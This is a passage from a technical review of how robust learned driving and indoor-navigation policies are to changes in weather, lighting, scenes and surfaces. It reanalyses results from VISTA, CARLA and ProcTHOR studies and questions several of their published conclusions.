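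The ViT's 17-point lead over the CNN is less certain. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch did about as well as CNNs in nearly the same conditions. Their CNN averaged 55% outside its training conditions, close to the 57% for Mallak and Maalouf's ViT, although Wang and colleagues' trials lasted about three times as long. The ViT's lead may reflect a weak CNN in Mallak and Maalouf's study rather than a general weakness of CNNs.

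Even with the best score, 88.5%, an agent would have only about a 33% chance (0.885⁹) of driving for a full minute without failing, if the score is the share of completed episodes and failures occur at a constant rate. This is a rough estimate, because real failures probably cluster at difficult places.

BLIP-2 is also very slow, taking 2.4 seconds for each decision. A simulator can wait that long, but a real car at 30 km/h would travel almost 20 m between decisions, and a whole test episode would allow fewer than three. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) traced nearly all the delay to the part of BLIP-2 that produces the patch descriptions. The delay seems to depend on the implementation, because Wang and colleagues ran a BLIP-2 policy on a real car at about three decisions a second. DINO takes about 40 ms and scores only 4.5 points less than BLIP-2, so it is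 the more practical choice.

### Night, snow and one difficult city

The drop caused by each factor varies widely between policies, which the averages don't show. The scores below come from tests with cars and compare a CNN trained from scratch with two BLIP-2 policies. All three trained in the countryside on dry summer days. The 2023 scores measure how much of a 20-second trial the car drives before its first failure.

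| Test condition | From scratch, Wang and colleagues | BLIP-2, Wang and colleagues | BLIP-2, Mallak and Maalouf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside, summer night | 30% | 89% | 92.1% |
| Countryside, winter snow | 14% | 96% | 99.1% |
| Countryside, autumn day | 90% | 91% | 96.6% |
| City, dry summer day | 55% | 62% | 60.6% |
| City, rainy summer day | 69% | 81% | 80.7% |
| City, dry summer night | 45% | 78% | 84.8% |

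On country roads, the 2023 BLIP-2 policy, which uses pretrained features, beat the CNN by 59 points at night and by 82 in snow. The roads in those recordings can't have been very hard to drive, since the BLIP-2 policy managed them, so the CNN must have failed mostly because the images looked unfamiliar.

In the city on a dry day, BLIP-2 improved the score by only 7 points. So Mallak and Maalouf's equal averages of 31% for scene and time do not apply to every policy. Their BLIP-2 policy lost 39.4 points when it moved to the city but only 7.9 when day turned to night.

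The dry daytime recordings of the city also seem to contain harder streets than the other city recordings. Mallak and Maalouf's BLIP-2 policy scored 60.6% in the city on a dry day, 80.7% in daytime rain and 84.8% at night. They suggest that street lighting may make important edges easier to see at night, but that cannot explain the better score in daytime rain. The CNN also did better in rain than on a dry day.

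Other results from VISTA fit this explanation. Mallak and colleagues tested nine further policies with BLIP-2 features, and every one scored lower in the city on a dry day than in rain or at night. With an earlier set of recordings, Amini and colleagues found that a policy trained to copy human drivers crashed in 8% of daytime tests and 0.8% of night tests. Darkness does not make driving easier, so those night roads were probably easier too.

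At least part of the loss in the city was avoidable. Mallak and colleagues raised the dry daytime score there from 62% to 82% by hiding a random half of the patches from the policy at each frame. They argue that neighbouring patches carry much of the same information, which lets a policy rely on accidental patterns.

Some of the loss at night may come from VISTA itself. When a virtual car strays far from the recorded path, VISTA has no pixels for part of the view and leaves it black. Wang and colleagues found that their policy had learned to use these dark areas when correcting its position. A policy that treats darkness as a sign of being off course could easily misread a night scene.

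The 7% figure for rain may come from a single test. It rained only in the city, so rain could be the sole change only if a policy had already trained there. The published table contains one such case, a BLIP-2 policy trained in three conditions, which scored 93.1%. That is 6.9 points below a perfect score, almost exactly the 6.86% that Mallak and Maalouf give for rain. If the figure does come from that test alone, it cannot be compared fairly with averages that include much weaker policies.

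The BLIP-2 policy lost only 2.7 points when animals replaced cars on its training roads. This is probably the most reliable result for any of the four factors, if VISTA added animals to its recordings the same way it added cars, because the road and the light could then stay the same.

### Whether combined changes add up

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that the effects of several changes are not additive. Moving to the city and to night together lowered performance by 28.6% on average, slightly less than either change alone, but changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81%. The policies with pretrained encoders even did better after three changes than after two.

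This last result depends on which tests are in each group. The one-change and two-change groups each include a test in the dry daytime city, where the BLIP-2 policy scored 60.6% with cars and 63.6% with animals. The three-change group has no such test. Without those two tests, the policy's average falls from 96% after one change to 92% after two and 90% after three, so the apparent recovery disappears.

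The small loss from city and night together is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the two effects added up, the BLIP-2 policy would lose 47.3 points in the city at night, but it lost 15.2. Streets and lighting may really interact, or the night recordings may show easier streets.

The 81% loss must come from a different policy, one trained in spring. Every night test in the tables is in summer, so a summer-trained policy cannot be tested on a new season and a new time of day together. The spring-trained ViT had the lowest average of the policies trained in a single season, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from combining the two changes and how much from the policy. Experiments in simulated houses, described later, can test combinations more directly because the house stays the same.

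### How the training recordings matter

Mallak and Maalouf also trained the plain ViT on five recordings from one season at a time. Its average scores were:

| Training season | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
| Winter, snow | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Spring, dry | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 45.4% |

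They conclude that winter training gives the best protection against a single change. But only one of the 16 conditions is a single change away from winter training, and it is the same snowy countryside with animals instead of cars. Summer training has five such conditions, including night and the city. The 98.0% therefore shows that replacing cars with animals hardly affected the winter policy, not how it would perform with only a change to darkness or a city. Averaged over all changes, winter and summer training were nearly equal.

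Mallak and Maalouf's headline claim about more data has a similar flaw. They report that increasing the number of recordings from five to 14 raised the average score by 11.8 points, from 45.4% to 57.2%. The five recordings were from spring and the 14 were from summer, so the season changed as well. When both sets were from summer, the score rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

This smaller gain was uneven. The score rose from 36.3% to 49.4% after three changes but fell from 65.5% to 63.3% after one. Mallak and Maalouf do not say how many times they trained each policy from a fresh random start, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A policy trained on a single autumn recording averaged 51.5%, more than the policy trained on five spring recordings, so the choice of recordings seems to matter at least as much as their number.

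Training in several conditions had mixed results. When Mallak and Maalouf added summer nights in the countryside to the BLIP-2 policy's training, its city score rose from 60.6% to 70.1% in dry daytime and from 84.8% to 89.2% at night. In rain, the score fell from 80.7% to 78.7% with cars and from 84.8% to 81.0% with animals. They describe the dry daytime result, which is only one of the urban tests, as an improvement in urban driving. The average gain over these four tests is 2 points.

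The policy's score on country roads at night with animals fell from 86.2% to 80.8% after night training with cars, although more variety in training should raise it. Each test had 100 episodes, so differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Even the 9.5-point gain in the city has a rough 95% interval of −4 to 23 points if the scores are shares of completed episodes.

Adding daytime city driving to the training set had a clearer effect. The score in the dry daytime city with animals rose to 87.5%, compared with 63.6% for the policy trained in one condition, and the score in the rainy city with cars rose to 93.1%, compared with 80.7%. Training in the city evidently helps with city driving, though the policy may have benefited from seeing the same streets. The next section compares steering trained in clear weather with steering trained in mixed weather, which better isolates the effect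 of varied weather.

### One image or sixteen

Several frames show how the scene is moving, which might help a policy when one frame is dark or blurred. Mallak and Maalouf gave a ViT 16 frames covering about one second of driving. It averaged 49.2% in unseen conditions, compared with 57.2% for the single-frame ViT. A CNN with a memory of earlier frames averaged 47.0%, compared with 40.4% for the single-frame CNN.

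Neither multi-frame policy had learned to drive reliably even in its training conditions, where the two scored 61% and 59%. Mallak and Maalouf say that these policies cope better with a first change, citing the ViT's small drop from 61.0% to 60.5%, but a small drop from such a low starting score does not show robustness.

The policies may have learned a misleading shortcut from motion. If the view swings to one side, the car is already turning, and the expert's next command will usually be similar to the last one. A policy can then predict the expert's steering without detecting where the road goes. Amini and colleagues found this problem in policies that used event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. The policies did well on recorded data but failed when they had to steer.

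Amini and colleagues reduced the problem by sometimes making the virtual car take a random action before recording the correct response, so that the motion no longer revealed that response. In tests on a real car, the average number of safety-driver interventions fell from 18 to 6.5. Mallak and Maalouf do not report using this remedy. Their results are a reason not to simply stack frames, but they do not show that motion is useless for driving in new conditions.

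### Evidence from other experiments

No other group appears to have repeated Mallak and Maalouf's closed-loop tests. The 2023 results show the same pattern in longer trials, but they come from the same simulator, and Maalouf worked on both studies. A proper repeat would need recordings of the same streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

Independent evidence supports pretraining. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 agents on a CARLA highway in clear weather, then tested them on the same highway in fog, rain and darkness. Keeping the highway the same avoids the main weakness of the VISTA tests. In the most severe conditions, agents with pretrained encoders did much better than those trained from scratch.

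In those tests, Jones and colleagues got the highest average performance under the most extreme changes by retraining only the last quarter of the encoder's layers, rather than freezing them all. Their agent with a frozen CLIP encoder did worst in training. It received a single description of the whole image, whereas Mallak and Maalouf's CLIP policy received one for each patch, which may explain why theirs did so well. In *FROST-Drive*, Dong (2026) found that a frozen encoder beat a fully retrained one on recorded real drives chosen for their unusual situations. Both studies suggest that too much retraining can destroy useful features, but only Jones and colleagues' result, from CARLA, comes from a closed-loop test.

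Pretrained features have also worked on a real car. On a rural test track, Wang and colleagues compared their BLIP-2 policy with one trained from scratch. While following the lane, the BLIP-2 policy had no crashes and the policy trained from scratch had 7.3 per kilometre. The BLIP-2 policy hit an obstacle in 1 of 50 trials, compared with 46 of 50 for the other policy. The tests took place two summers after the training recordings, on different stretches of road.

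Editing real photographs is another way to change one factor while keeping the road fixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of six driving policies on photographs with a pedestrian removed or the scene relit to look like night. The policies planned paths but did not drive them. Removing a pedestrian near the car's path barely changed the plans, and where the pedestrian stood directly on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. A policy can therefore seem steady under changing conditions partly because it ignores things that should affect its driving.

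## Training in clear weather against training in varied weather

A policy trained only in clear weather can lose nearly all its driving ability when the road is wet or the sun is low. Researchers reduce that loss by varying the simulator's weather during training, or by keeping the weather fixed and distorting the camera images. In CARLA, both methods work best when the training variation resembles the change at test time. There is much less evidence that varied weather also helps on unfamiliar roads.

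### Clear-trained and mixed-trained steering on the same road

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained two steering networks for each of two CARLA roads, a highway loop in Town04 and an arterial road in Town06. One network trained only under a clear sky, and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Each network controls only the steering, and the car keeps to 20 mph (32 km/h).

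A lap fails if any part of the car leaves its lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the car's centre can be at most (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m from the centre of the lane. That distance is the cross-track error, and its limit is 67 cm, or 2.19 feet. Each network drove three laps in each condition. The worst errors were:

| Condition | Town04, clear-trained | Town04, mixed-trained | Town06, clear-trained | Town06, mixed-trained |
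|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 28 cm | 12 cm | 42 cm | 40 cm |
| Fog | 40 cm | 11 cm | left the lane | 59 cm |
| Night | left the lane | 26 cm | left the lane | 30 cm |
| Low sun | left the lane | 16 cm | left the lane | 67 cm |

Low sun was harder than night for the mixed-trained network in Town06. At that sun angle, the terrain puts the whole road in shadow, but CARLA doesn't switch the headlights on until night.

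The clear-trained networks' failures were avoidable, because the mixed-trained networks stayed in their lanes using the same camera.

The mixed-trained networks had already encountered all four conditions on the same road, so their results are in-distribution and don't measure performance in unseen weather. They were also larger, with three times as many neurons in Town04 and twice as many in Town06. The size difference could explain some of the improvement in clear weather, but probably not every failure at night.

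Ghalan and colleagues also required each mixed-trained network to pass in all four conditions before they analysed it, so its passes were guaranteed. But when they trained 16 more networks in mixed weather in Town06, using two network sizes and eight random seeds, none passed a stricter version of the driving test. Every network that reached the fog test failed it.

### What formal verification adds between the tested conditions

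A lap in fog tests one strength of fog. Ghalan and colleagues used formal verification, which computes limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, to cover the strengths in between. Their method has four steps:

1. Render the view from one point on the road twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun.
2. Define every blend of the two images as x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength).
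3. Divide that range into 16 pieces and compute, for each piece, an interval that must contain the network's steering.
4. Subtract the steering on the clear image, average the differences along the lap and compare the result with a tolerance.

The third step uses an algorithm called CROWN. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. CROWN bounds this function above and below with straight lines, which lets it carry a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The resulting interval may be wider than the true range of steering but never narrower.

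The tolerance comes from a simple model of a car. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 67 cm. Ghalan and colleagues chose T from their highway drives and used the same value in Town06.

Certification proves that no combination of blend strengths can push a network's average steering change past the tolerance, even if the strength differs at every point. Driving could not establish this, because trying ten strengths at each of Town06's 133 measured points would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier certified the mixed-trained network for all three conditions in Town04. This is a form of interpolation test, because the network had trained on both ends of each range but not on the blends.

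The proof covers blended images, which differ from images of intermediate weather. For example, averaging a clear image and a night image lit by headlights produces a double exposure rather than a picture of dusk. The proof also covers only the views from the measured points, so it doesn't cover what a car sees when it drifts away from them.

Averaging the error over the lap is a more serious weakness. The measured points in Town06 span about three and a half minutes of driving, but according to the study's model, an error lasting 1.85 seconds can put the car out of its lane. A car that steers too far left on one bend and too far right on another can also have an average error near zero.

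Two failures in Town06 suggest that this matters in practice. In full-strength fog and low sun, the clear-trained network's average error was only 0.69 and 0.37 of the tolerance, respectively, yet the car left the lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to larger errors at intermediate strengths, 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. But the car drove at full strength, so those larger errors cannot have caused the failures. Brief errors that don't show up in the average are a likelier cause.

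The verifier's result matched the driving result in 10 of 12 cases, excluding clear weather, where the certificate is true by definition. Both mismatches involved the mixed-trained network, in fog and at night in Town06. It stayed in its lane in both, but the verifier found that fog or darkness varying in strength from point to point could push its average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. CARLA's weather does not vary in this way. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet tested driving in the intermediate conditions that they predict to be dangerous.

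### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation makes varied training systematic. The experimenter chooses which simulator settings to vary and a range for each. Before each episode or recorded drive, the program draws a random value for every setting, renders the scene accordingly and trains the policy on the result. If c stands for the settings, p for the distribution they come from and J(π, c) for the score of policy π under those settings, training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

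maximise E_{c∼p}[J(π, c)]

Because training optimises an average over p, a policy can score well and still fail in a rare combination of settings. Training also doesn't directly reward good performance outside p. The hope is that a wide enough range of settings will make an unseen condition look like another random draw.

Domain randomization grew out of attempts to move robots from simulators to the real world. Tobin, Fong and colleagues described it in 2017 in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. Sadeghi and Levine used it the same year to train a drone to avoid collisions in hallways. Early versions mainly varied textures and the objects that block the view. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SECANT* that choosing good ranges takes a lot of manual work.

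Image augmentation takes less work than changing the simulator because it alters only the finished image. It can darken the whole image or add noise, but an ordinary colour change cannot add a reflection to a puddle or lengthen a shadow, because it doesn't use the positions of the road and the sun.

### One training weather against twelve

Müller, Koltun and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, ran the comparison that CARLA's original experiment lacked. Their basic policies trained in Town 1 on clear days, and another policy trained there in weather drawn at random from 12 types. The team held out Town 2 and a type of weather not among the 12, a cloudy day after rain. All the policies learned by imitating 28 hours of recorded driving without traffic. Each policy made 25 trips in each combination of town and weather.

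The policies that mapped images directly to actions and were trained only on clear days completed no trips in the new weather, even in the training town. With 25 trips, the 95% Wilson interval for zero successes extends to about 13%, so the failure is close to total. Randomly altering the images during training did not help. The policy trained in 12 weather conditions completed some trips.

This supports the explanation that Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave for the 2017 results, where an imitation agent trained in four weathers lost only 2 percentage points in new weather. Training in several weathers seems to be a large part of why that agent's performance held steady. The similarity of the conditions limits this support, though. One of the four weathers in 2017 was a day just after rain, which is nearly the weather in which Müller and colleagues' clear-trained policies failed. Their 12 weathers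 may also have included some that were very similar to the held-out one.

The image changes may have failed here because they were mild and none resembled a wet road reflecting a cloudy sky. Most affected only 5 to 20% of training images, and all of them altered colour, brightness, sharpness or random pixels. However, similar changes greatly helped Khanzada and Kwon's agents in unseen towns under a constant sky.

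Müller and colleagues got better results by hiding most of the weather's visual effects from the policy. A separate network labels each pixel as road or not road, and the policy receives only those labels. The policy outputs two points for the car to drive through, and a simple controller steers towards them. In the held-out weather, this system did better in both towns than the policy trained in 12 weathers. Adding image changes doubled its success when both town and weather were new.

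Varied images also contributed to that result through the labelling network. This network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of more than 20,000 labelled photographs from dozens of real cities. On simulated images, it scored 92.2 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 97.5 for a network trained in the simulator. On real photographs, it scored 87.4, compared with 56.7 for the simulator-trained network.

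The systems ranked in the same order when tested on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck. In 11 short drives on real roads, the best policy that took images directly succeeded 27% of the time, and neither heavy augmentation nor the 12 simulated weathers improved on that. The system with road labels succeeded in 82% of drives, or 100% when trained on altered images, a difference of two drives.

### Distorting the images when every training day is clear

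RL agents can also train at clear noon with altered images, but strong alterations disrupt the learning itself. The methods below build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm with two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a on seeing image s. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The critic learns from a target that depends partly on its own estimates,

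y = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next image and γ is a discount on later rewards. If distortion makes V(s′) erratic, the critic has to chase an erratic target.

SVEA, a 2021 method from Hansen, Su and Wang, keeps the target clean. It computes y from the unaltered next image, then trains the critic to predict that same y from both the original image s and an altered copy s_α:

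(Q(s, a) − y)² + (Q(s_α, a) − y)²

The critic thereby learns that the alteration does not change how good an action is.

SGQN, which Bertoin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is designed to make the critic rely less on the background. It measures how much a small change to each pixel would change Q, keeps the most influential pixels and blacks out the rest. Training pushes the critic to give the masked image the same value as the full one. Another network learns to match the influential regions in original and altered images.

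Fan and colleagues' method, SECANT, separates learning to drive from learning to ignore appearances. An expert trains first, by SAC, on images with only random cropping. A student then copies the expert without using any reward. The expert sees the clean image while the student sees a heavily distorted version of the same one, and the student's loss is the distance between their actions:

‖π_student(f(s)) − π_expert(s)‖

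where f is the distortion. The student does the driving for most of this stage, as in DAgger. The distortions include coloured patches, random filters and blends with unrelated photographs, in which the photograph can make up 40 to 80% of the picture.

The two stages make a large difference. On a task with a simulated running cheetah whose colours change at test time, SECANT scored 582, compared with 296 for an agent trained by RL directly on strong distortions and 100 for one trained with cropping alone. The student can tolerate strong distortion because the distortion does not change its target action.

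SCPL, from Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, combines several of these ideas in one training run:

1. Train the critic towards the same target on original and altered images, as SVEA does.
2. Mask all but the most influential pixels (the top 10% in CARLA) and require the same value as before, for both versions of the image.
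3. Train the encoder to predict the reward and its own description of the next image, again from both versions.
4. Penalise the policy when its action probabilities differ between the two versions.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the steps that train the critic. On simulated bodies moving in front of distracting videos, plain SAC averaged 145 points. Adding the first two steps raised this to 733, the action penalty raised it further to 819, and the full method reached 853.

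Sun and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the action penalty. Let α be the largest difference between two policies' action probabilities in any state, and ε the largest advantage, meaning how far one action's value can differ from the policy's average. They state that the loss in total reward is at most 2εγα²/(1−γ)². This bound is too small when α is small. Suppose one policy never earns anything, and another has a 0.001 chance at each step of taking an action that earns one point. With γ = 0.99, their totals differ by 0.1, but the bound is only about 0.02.

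The lemmas in the same proof support a weaker bound, 2εα/(1−γ), which gives 0.2 in this example, so consistent actions still limit the loss. However, the bound requires consistent actions on the test images, and training on distorted noon images does not guarantee consistency at sunset.

### Rain at noon and rain at sunset

Sun and colleagues trained agents at clear noon on the Town04 highway and measured how far they drove without a collision. The averages come from three training runs and ten episodes per weather:

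| Weather | Plain SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 ± 110 | 297 ± 14 | 614 ± 41 | 643 ± 87 |
| Wet noon | 468 ± 68 | 353 ± 112 | 473 ± 187 | 564 ± 123 |
| Hard rain, noon | 306 ± 114 | 268 ± 89 | 406 ± 63 | 442 ± 199 |
| Wet sunset | 23 ± 16 | 125 ± 36 | 39 ± 17 | 271 ± 28 |
| Soft rain, sunset | 45 ± 25 | 22 ± 5 | 59 ± 44 | 243 ± 29 |
| Moderate rain, sunset | 44 ± 24 | 42 ± 31 | 63 ± 46 | 242 ± 11 |

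The sun's position affected performance far more than rain did. Plain SAC lost about a third of its distance in hard rain at noon, but at least 90% in all three sunset conditions. At sunset, it did no worse in soft or moderate rain than on a wet road without rain. Rain may also have made the road slippery in these tests, so the change in the images may not explain all of the loss in hard rain.

SCPL's clear advantage was at sunset, when it drove about 250 on average and no other method exceeded 65. In hard rain at noon, it lost 31% of its training distance and plain SAC lost 35%, so SCPL drove further than SAC mainly because it already drove further in training. Its lead over SGQN in that weather was only 36, with a standard error of about 120 if the ± figures describe the spread between training runs.

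SVEA drove a shorter distance than plain SAC even in training, and its average over the five new weathers was also slightly lower. Its clean target evidently did not fully prevent training on altered images from hurting performance. But Sun and colleagues ran SVEA as a competitor to their own method, for only 200,000 training steps, and it might have caught up with more training.

Fan and colleagues had used the same highway and the same weathers in 2021. Their averages, in metres, come from five training runs:

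| Weather | SAC with cropping | Domain randomisation | Random filters | SECANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 684 ± 114 | 486 ± 141 | 648 ± 61 | 596 ± 77 |
| Wet, cloudy noon | 283 ± 85 | 595 ± 260 | 557 ± 107 | 629 ± 204 |
| Hard rain, noon | 235 ± 129 | 341 ± 96 | 458 ± 72 | 541 ± 96 |
| Wet sunset | 26 ± 18 | 9 ± 11 | 284 ± 84 | 397 ± 99 |
| Soft rain, sunset | 38 ± 25 | 25 ± 41 | 251 ± 104 | 435 ± 66 |
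| Moderate rain, sunset | 37 ± 16 | 24 ± 24 | 233 ± 117 | 470 ± 202 |

SAC with cropping is the same kind of agent as SECANT's expert. At sunset it drove less than 40 m, while students trained by such experts drove about 400 m or more, although neither kind of agent had trained at sunset. The students' advantage can only have come from the distortions, since they learned to drive entirely from the experts.

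Domain randomisation did well at wet noon and failed completely at sunset. Fan and colleagues deliberately trained it on a narrower range of conditions than they tested, and that range probably included no low sun. The result therefore shows how little domain randomisation protects an agent outside its training range, not that it is worse than image augmentation. With random filters, which recolour the image without imitating any real weather, the agent still scored over 200 m at sunset.

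Fan and colleagues report that SECANT drove 47.7% further than earlier methods. That figure is the average of its percentage gains over the best earlier method in each weather. SECANT's average distance was 39% greater than that of random filters, the strongest earlier method overall.

SECANT's agent also drove further at sunset than SCPL's, but their views were very different. SECANT's agent, which trained for 500,000 steps, had five cameras covering 300 degrees, while SCPL's used much smaller images. Sun and colleagues did not test SECANT in CARLA, so their reported 69% lead over previous methods does not include a comparison with what may be the strongest one.

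Yuan and colleagues got yet another ranking when they ran eight methods in one codebase, with five seeds each. They varied rain, wetness and light in CARLA at three levels of difficulty. The best method was SRM, which removes random bands of fine or coarse detail from the training images. SGQN did poorly, and they suggest that its masks suit tasks where the agent's own body is in view, unlike the view from a driver's seat. An encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs did worse in dark scenes, which contain little of the fine detail it had learned to use.

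Yuan and colleagues suspect that one of their agents, DrQ, kept part of its score in new weather because it had come to choose much the same actions whatever the camera showed. A policy that hardly uses the image is unaffected by rain, and on a highway it can still cover some distance.

### Whether varied weather helps on unseen roads

Müller and colleagues' results show that a policy can get better at handling new roads without getting better at handling new weather. When a policy that drove directly from images output points to drive through, instead of steering and throttle, its success in Town 2 roughly doubled, but it still completed no trips in the new weather. Müller and colleagues credit training in 12 weathers with some success in unseen weather, but do not claim that it helped with the new town.

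Training in varied weather could plausibly help a policy drive on new roads. If the policy learns to ignore colour and brightness, the unfamiliar surfaces of another town should affect it less, as happened with Khanzada and Kwon's augmented agents. But the junctions in Town 1 are the same in all 12 weathers, so the policy can still memorise them.

The effect of bad weather also depends on the road. In Ghalan and colleagues' study, the clear-trained network stayed in its lane in fog on the highway but not on the arterial, where the tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. They ruled out network size and image resolution as reasons why fog was harder on the arterial. They trained a separate network for each road, so this comparison does not test whether steering learned on one road carries over to the other.

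Yuan and colleagues trained agents on highways, then tested them in tunnels and on narrow roads and roundabouts. Every method did badly, which they take as evidence that current methods cannot handle changes in the structure of a scene. But the tests were run in hard rain at sunset, and low sun alone stopped most of Sun and colleagues' agents on the highway where those agents had trained. Repeating the drives at clear noon would show how much of the failure was due to the roads.

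## The same house with new surfaces, light or a degraded camera

A program can repaint the walls of a simulated house without moving the rooms or furniture, so researchers can easily change one thing at a time. Srivastava and colleagues did this with eight types of agent. New surface materials cut average success from 94% to 66%, while new lighting cut it only to 92%. Other researchers have degraded the camera image instead and found that low light can do much more harm.

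### One house in several versions

In each episode of Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, the agent starts somewhere in a ProcTHOR house and has to reach a particular object, such as a bed or a fridge. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees either way, or tilt its camera up or down. It succeeds if it gets within 1.5 m of the object and has it in view in at most 200 steps. The reward is 10 points for success and 1 point for each metre by which the agent reduces its straight-line distance to the object, minus a small penalty per step.

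Each of the 200 agents (five seeds of each type per house) trains for 300,000 steps in one of five houses, which each have roughly 8 to 43 square metres of reachable floor. The tests in every version of a house begin from the same 25 positions, none of which the agents started from in training.

Each altered version changes one of six factors: the surface materials of walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky; the look of the goal object; the look of the other objects; or the clutter, meaning two to eight small extra items. None of these factors varies during training. Srivastava and colleagues checked in the simulator that every version kept the same reachable floor, usable starting positions and number of goal objects.

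Five of the agent types use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and has no world model. Plain PPO trains its image network from scratch. A second version also trains from scratch, but with random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the images. The other three train a small policy on a frozen encoder:

- MAE learned by filling in the missing pixels of partly hidden photographs.
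- I-JEPA learned by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels.
- DINOv2, a successor to the DINO encoder in the driving tests, is a larger network than the other two and learned from more images.

The remaining three types use world models. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing the camera image from its hidden state. TD-MPC2 predicts only future hidden states, rewards and long-term value. At each step it tries 512 short action sequences inside its model, keeps the best 64 and samples new sequences around them. After six rounds it carries out the first action of the plan. The last is TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features in place of the raw image.

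The success rates after a single change were:

| Agent | Unchanged | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 93% | 75% | 86% | 58% | 59% |
| PPO with augmentation | 93% | 93% | 87% | 88% | 78% | 59% |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 89% | 90% | 90% | 84% | 82% | 53% |
| PPO with MAE | 92% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% | 47% |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 72% |
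| DreamerV3 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 89% | 98% | 71% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 75% |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 89% |
| Average | 94% | 92% | 89% | 90% | 86% | 66% |

With clutter, the average was 94%. The table omits the five DreamerV3 agents that never learned the house they trained in, and its goal-object column covers only the four houses where a replacement object fitted in the same spot.

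Lighting had a small effect, but only a mild change was tested. The new lighting altered pixel values by 3 to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, a much smaller change than nightfall on a CARLA highway.

### Dependence on surfaces and dependence on one bed

New surfaces reduced performance more than any other change for every type of agent except PPO. Walls, floors and ceilings fill most of the camera's view, so changing their appearance changes most of the input. The agent may also use them to work out where it is. The goal was in the same place in every training episode, so an agent that recognised the wall beside the bedroom door could head for a remembered spot. Srivastava and colleagues accept that the drop in performance may come partly from the loss of these landmarks and partly from a more general sensitivity to appearance.

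PPO lost about as much from a new goal object as from new surfaces. Its success fell from 94% to 58% when only the goal's appearance changed, although the goal covers few pixels. In the house where the goal was a fridge, success fell to 33%. The replacement fridge had a slightly different shape, which moved its nearest surface by up to 49 cm. TD-MPC2 still reached the replacement 99% of the time, so PPO seems to have learned to look for one particular fridge.

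The other agents' steady results do not prove that they recognise beds and fridges in general. An agent never has to signal that it has arrived, so it can succeed by walking to the right spot and facing the right way. TD-MPC2 lost 1 point when the goal object changed and 24 when the surfaces changed, as one would expect of an agent that finds the bed by knowing the house. Moving the bed to another room would test this, but the goal never moves in these experiments.

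The size of the surface effect is uncertain because each house was repainted only once. Averaged over the agent types, the losses in the five houses were 9, 11, 31, 32 and 58 points, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of about 20. The standard error is therefore about 9 points, and a rough 95% interval for houses and repaints in general runs from 4 to 53. The study's ±2 points describes the spread between random seeds, not between houses. It is more certain that new surfaces cause the largest loss of any single change, because leaving out any one house still gives an average loss of 21 to 33 points for surfaces and at most 10 for any other change.

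Several agents still did well in the smallest house. With all the changes applied at once, plain PPO succeeded there 79% of the time, compared with 4% in the house with the worst repaint. An agent that wanders for 200 steps in 8 square metres may find the bed by luck. A random agent's score would show how much of the 79% could be luck.

### Whether the size of the image change predicts the damage

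Srivastava and colleagues tested whether agents perform worse the more the image changes, using two measures of how different a changed house looks from the original. If that were true, researchers could predict failures without running an agent.

The colour shift compares the overall distribution of pixel values. Let F_A(k) be the share of pixels in the original house with a value of k or less, and F_B(k) the same share in the changed house. The shift is

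W = Σ |F_A(k) − F_B(k)|, summed over k = 0, …, 254

for each of the three colour channels, then averaged. It gives the average number of levels by which pixels would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second measure compares the same view in both houses pixel by pixel and averages the differences. Only the second depends on where in the image a change occurs. If the left half of an image is black and the right half white, swapping the halves leaves W at zero but changes every pixel by 255 levels.

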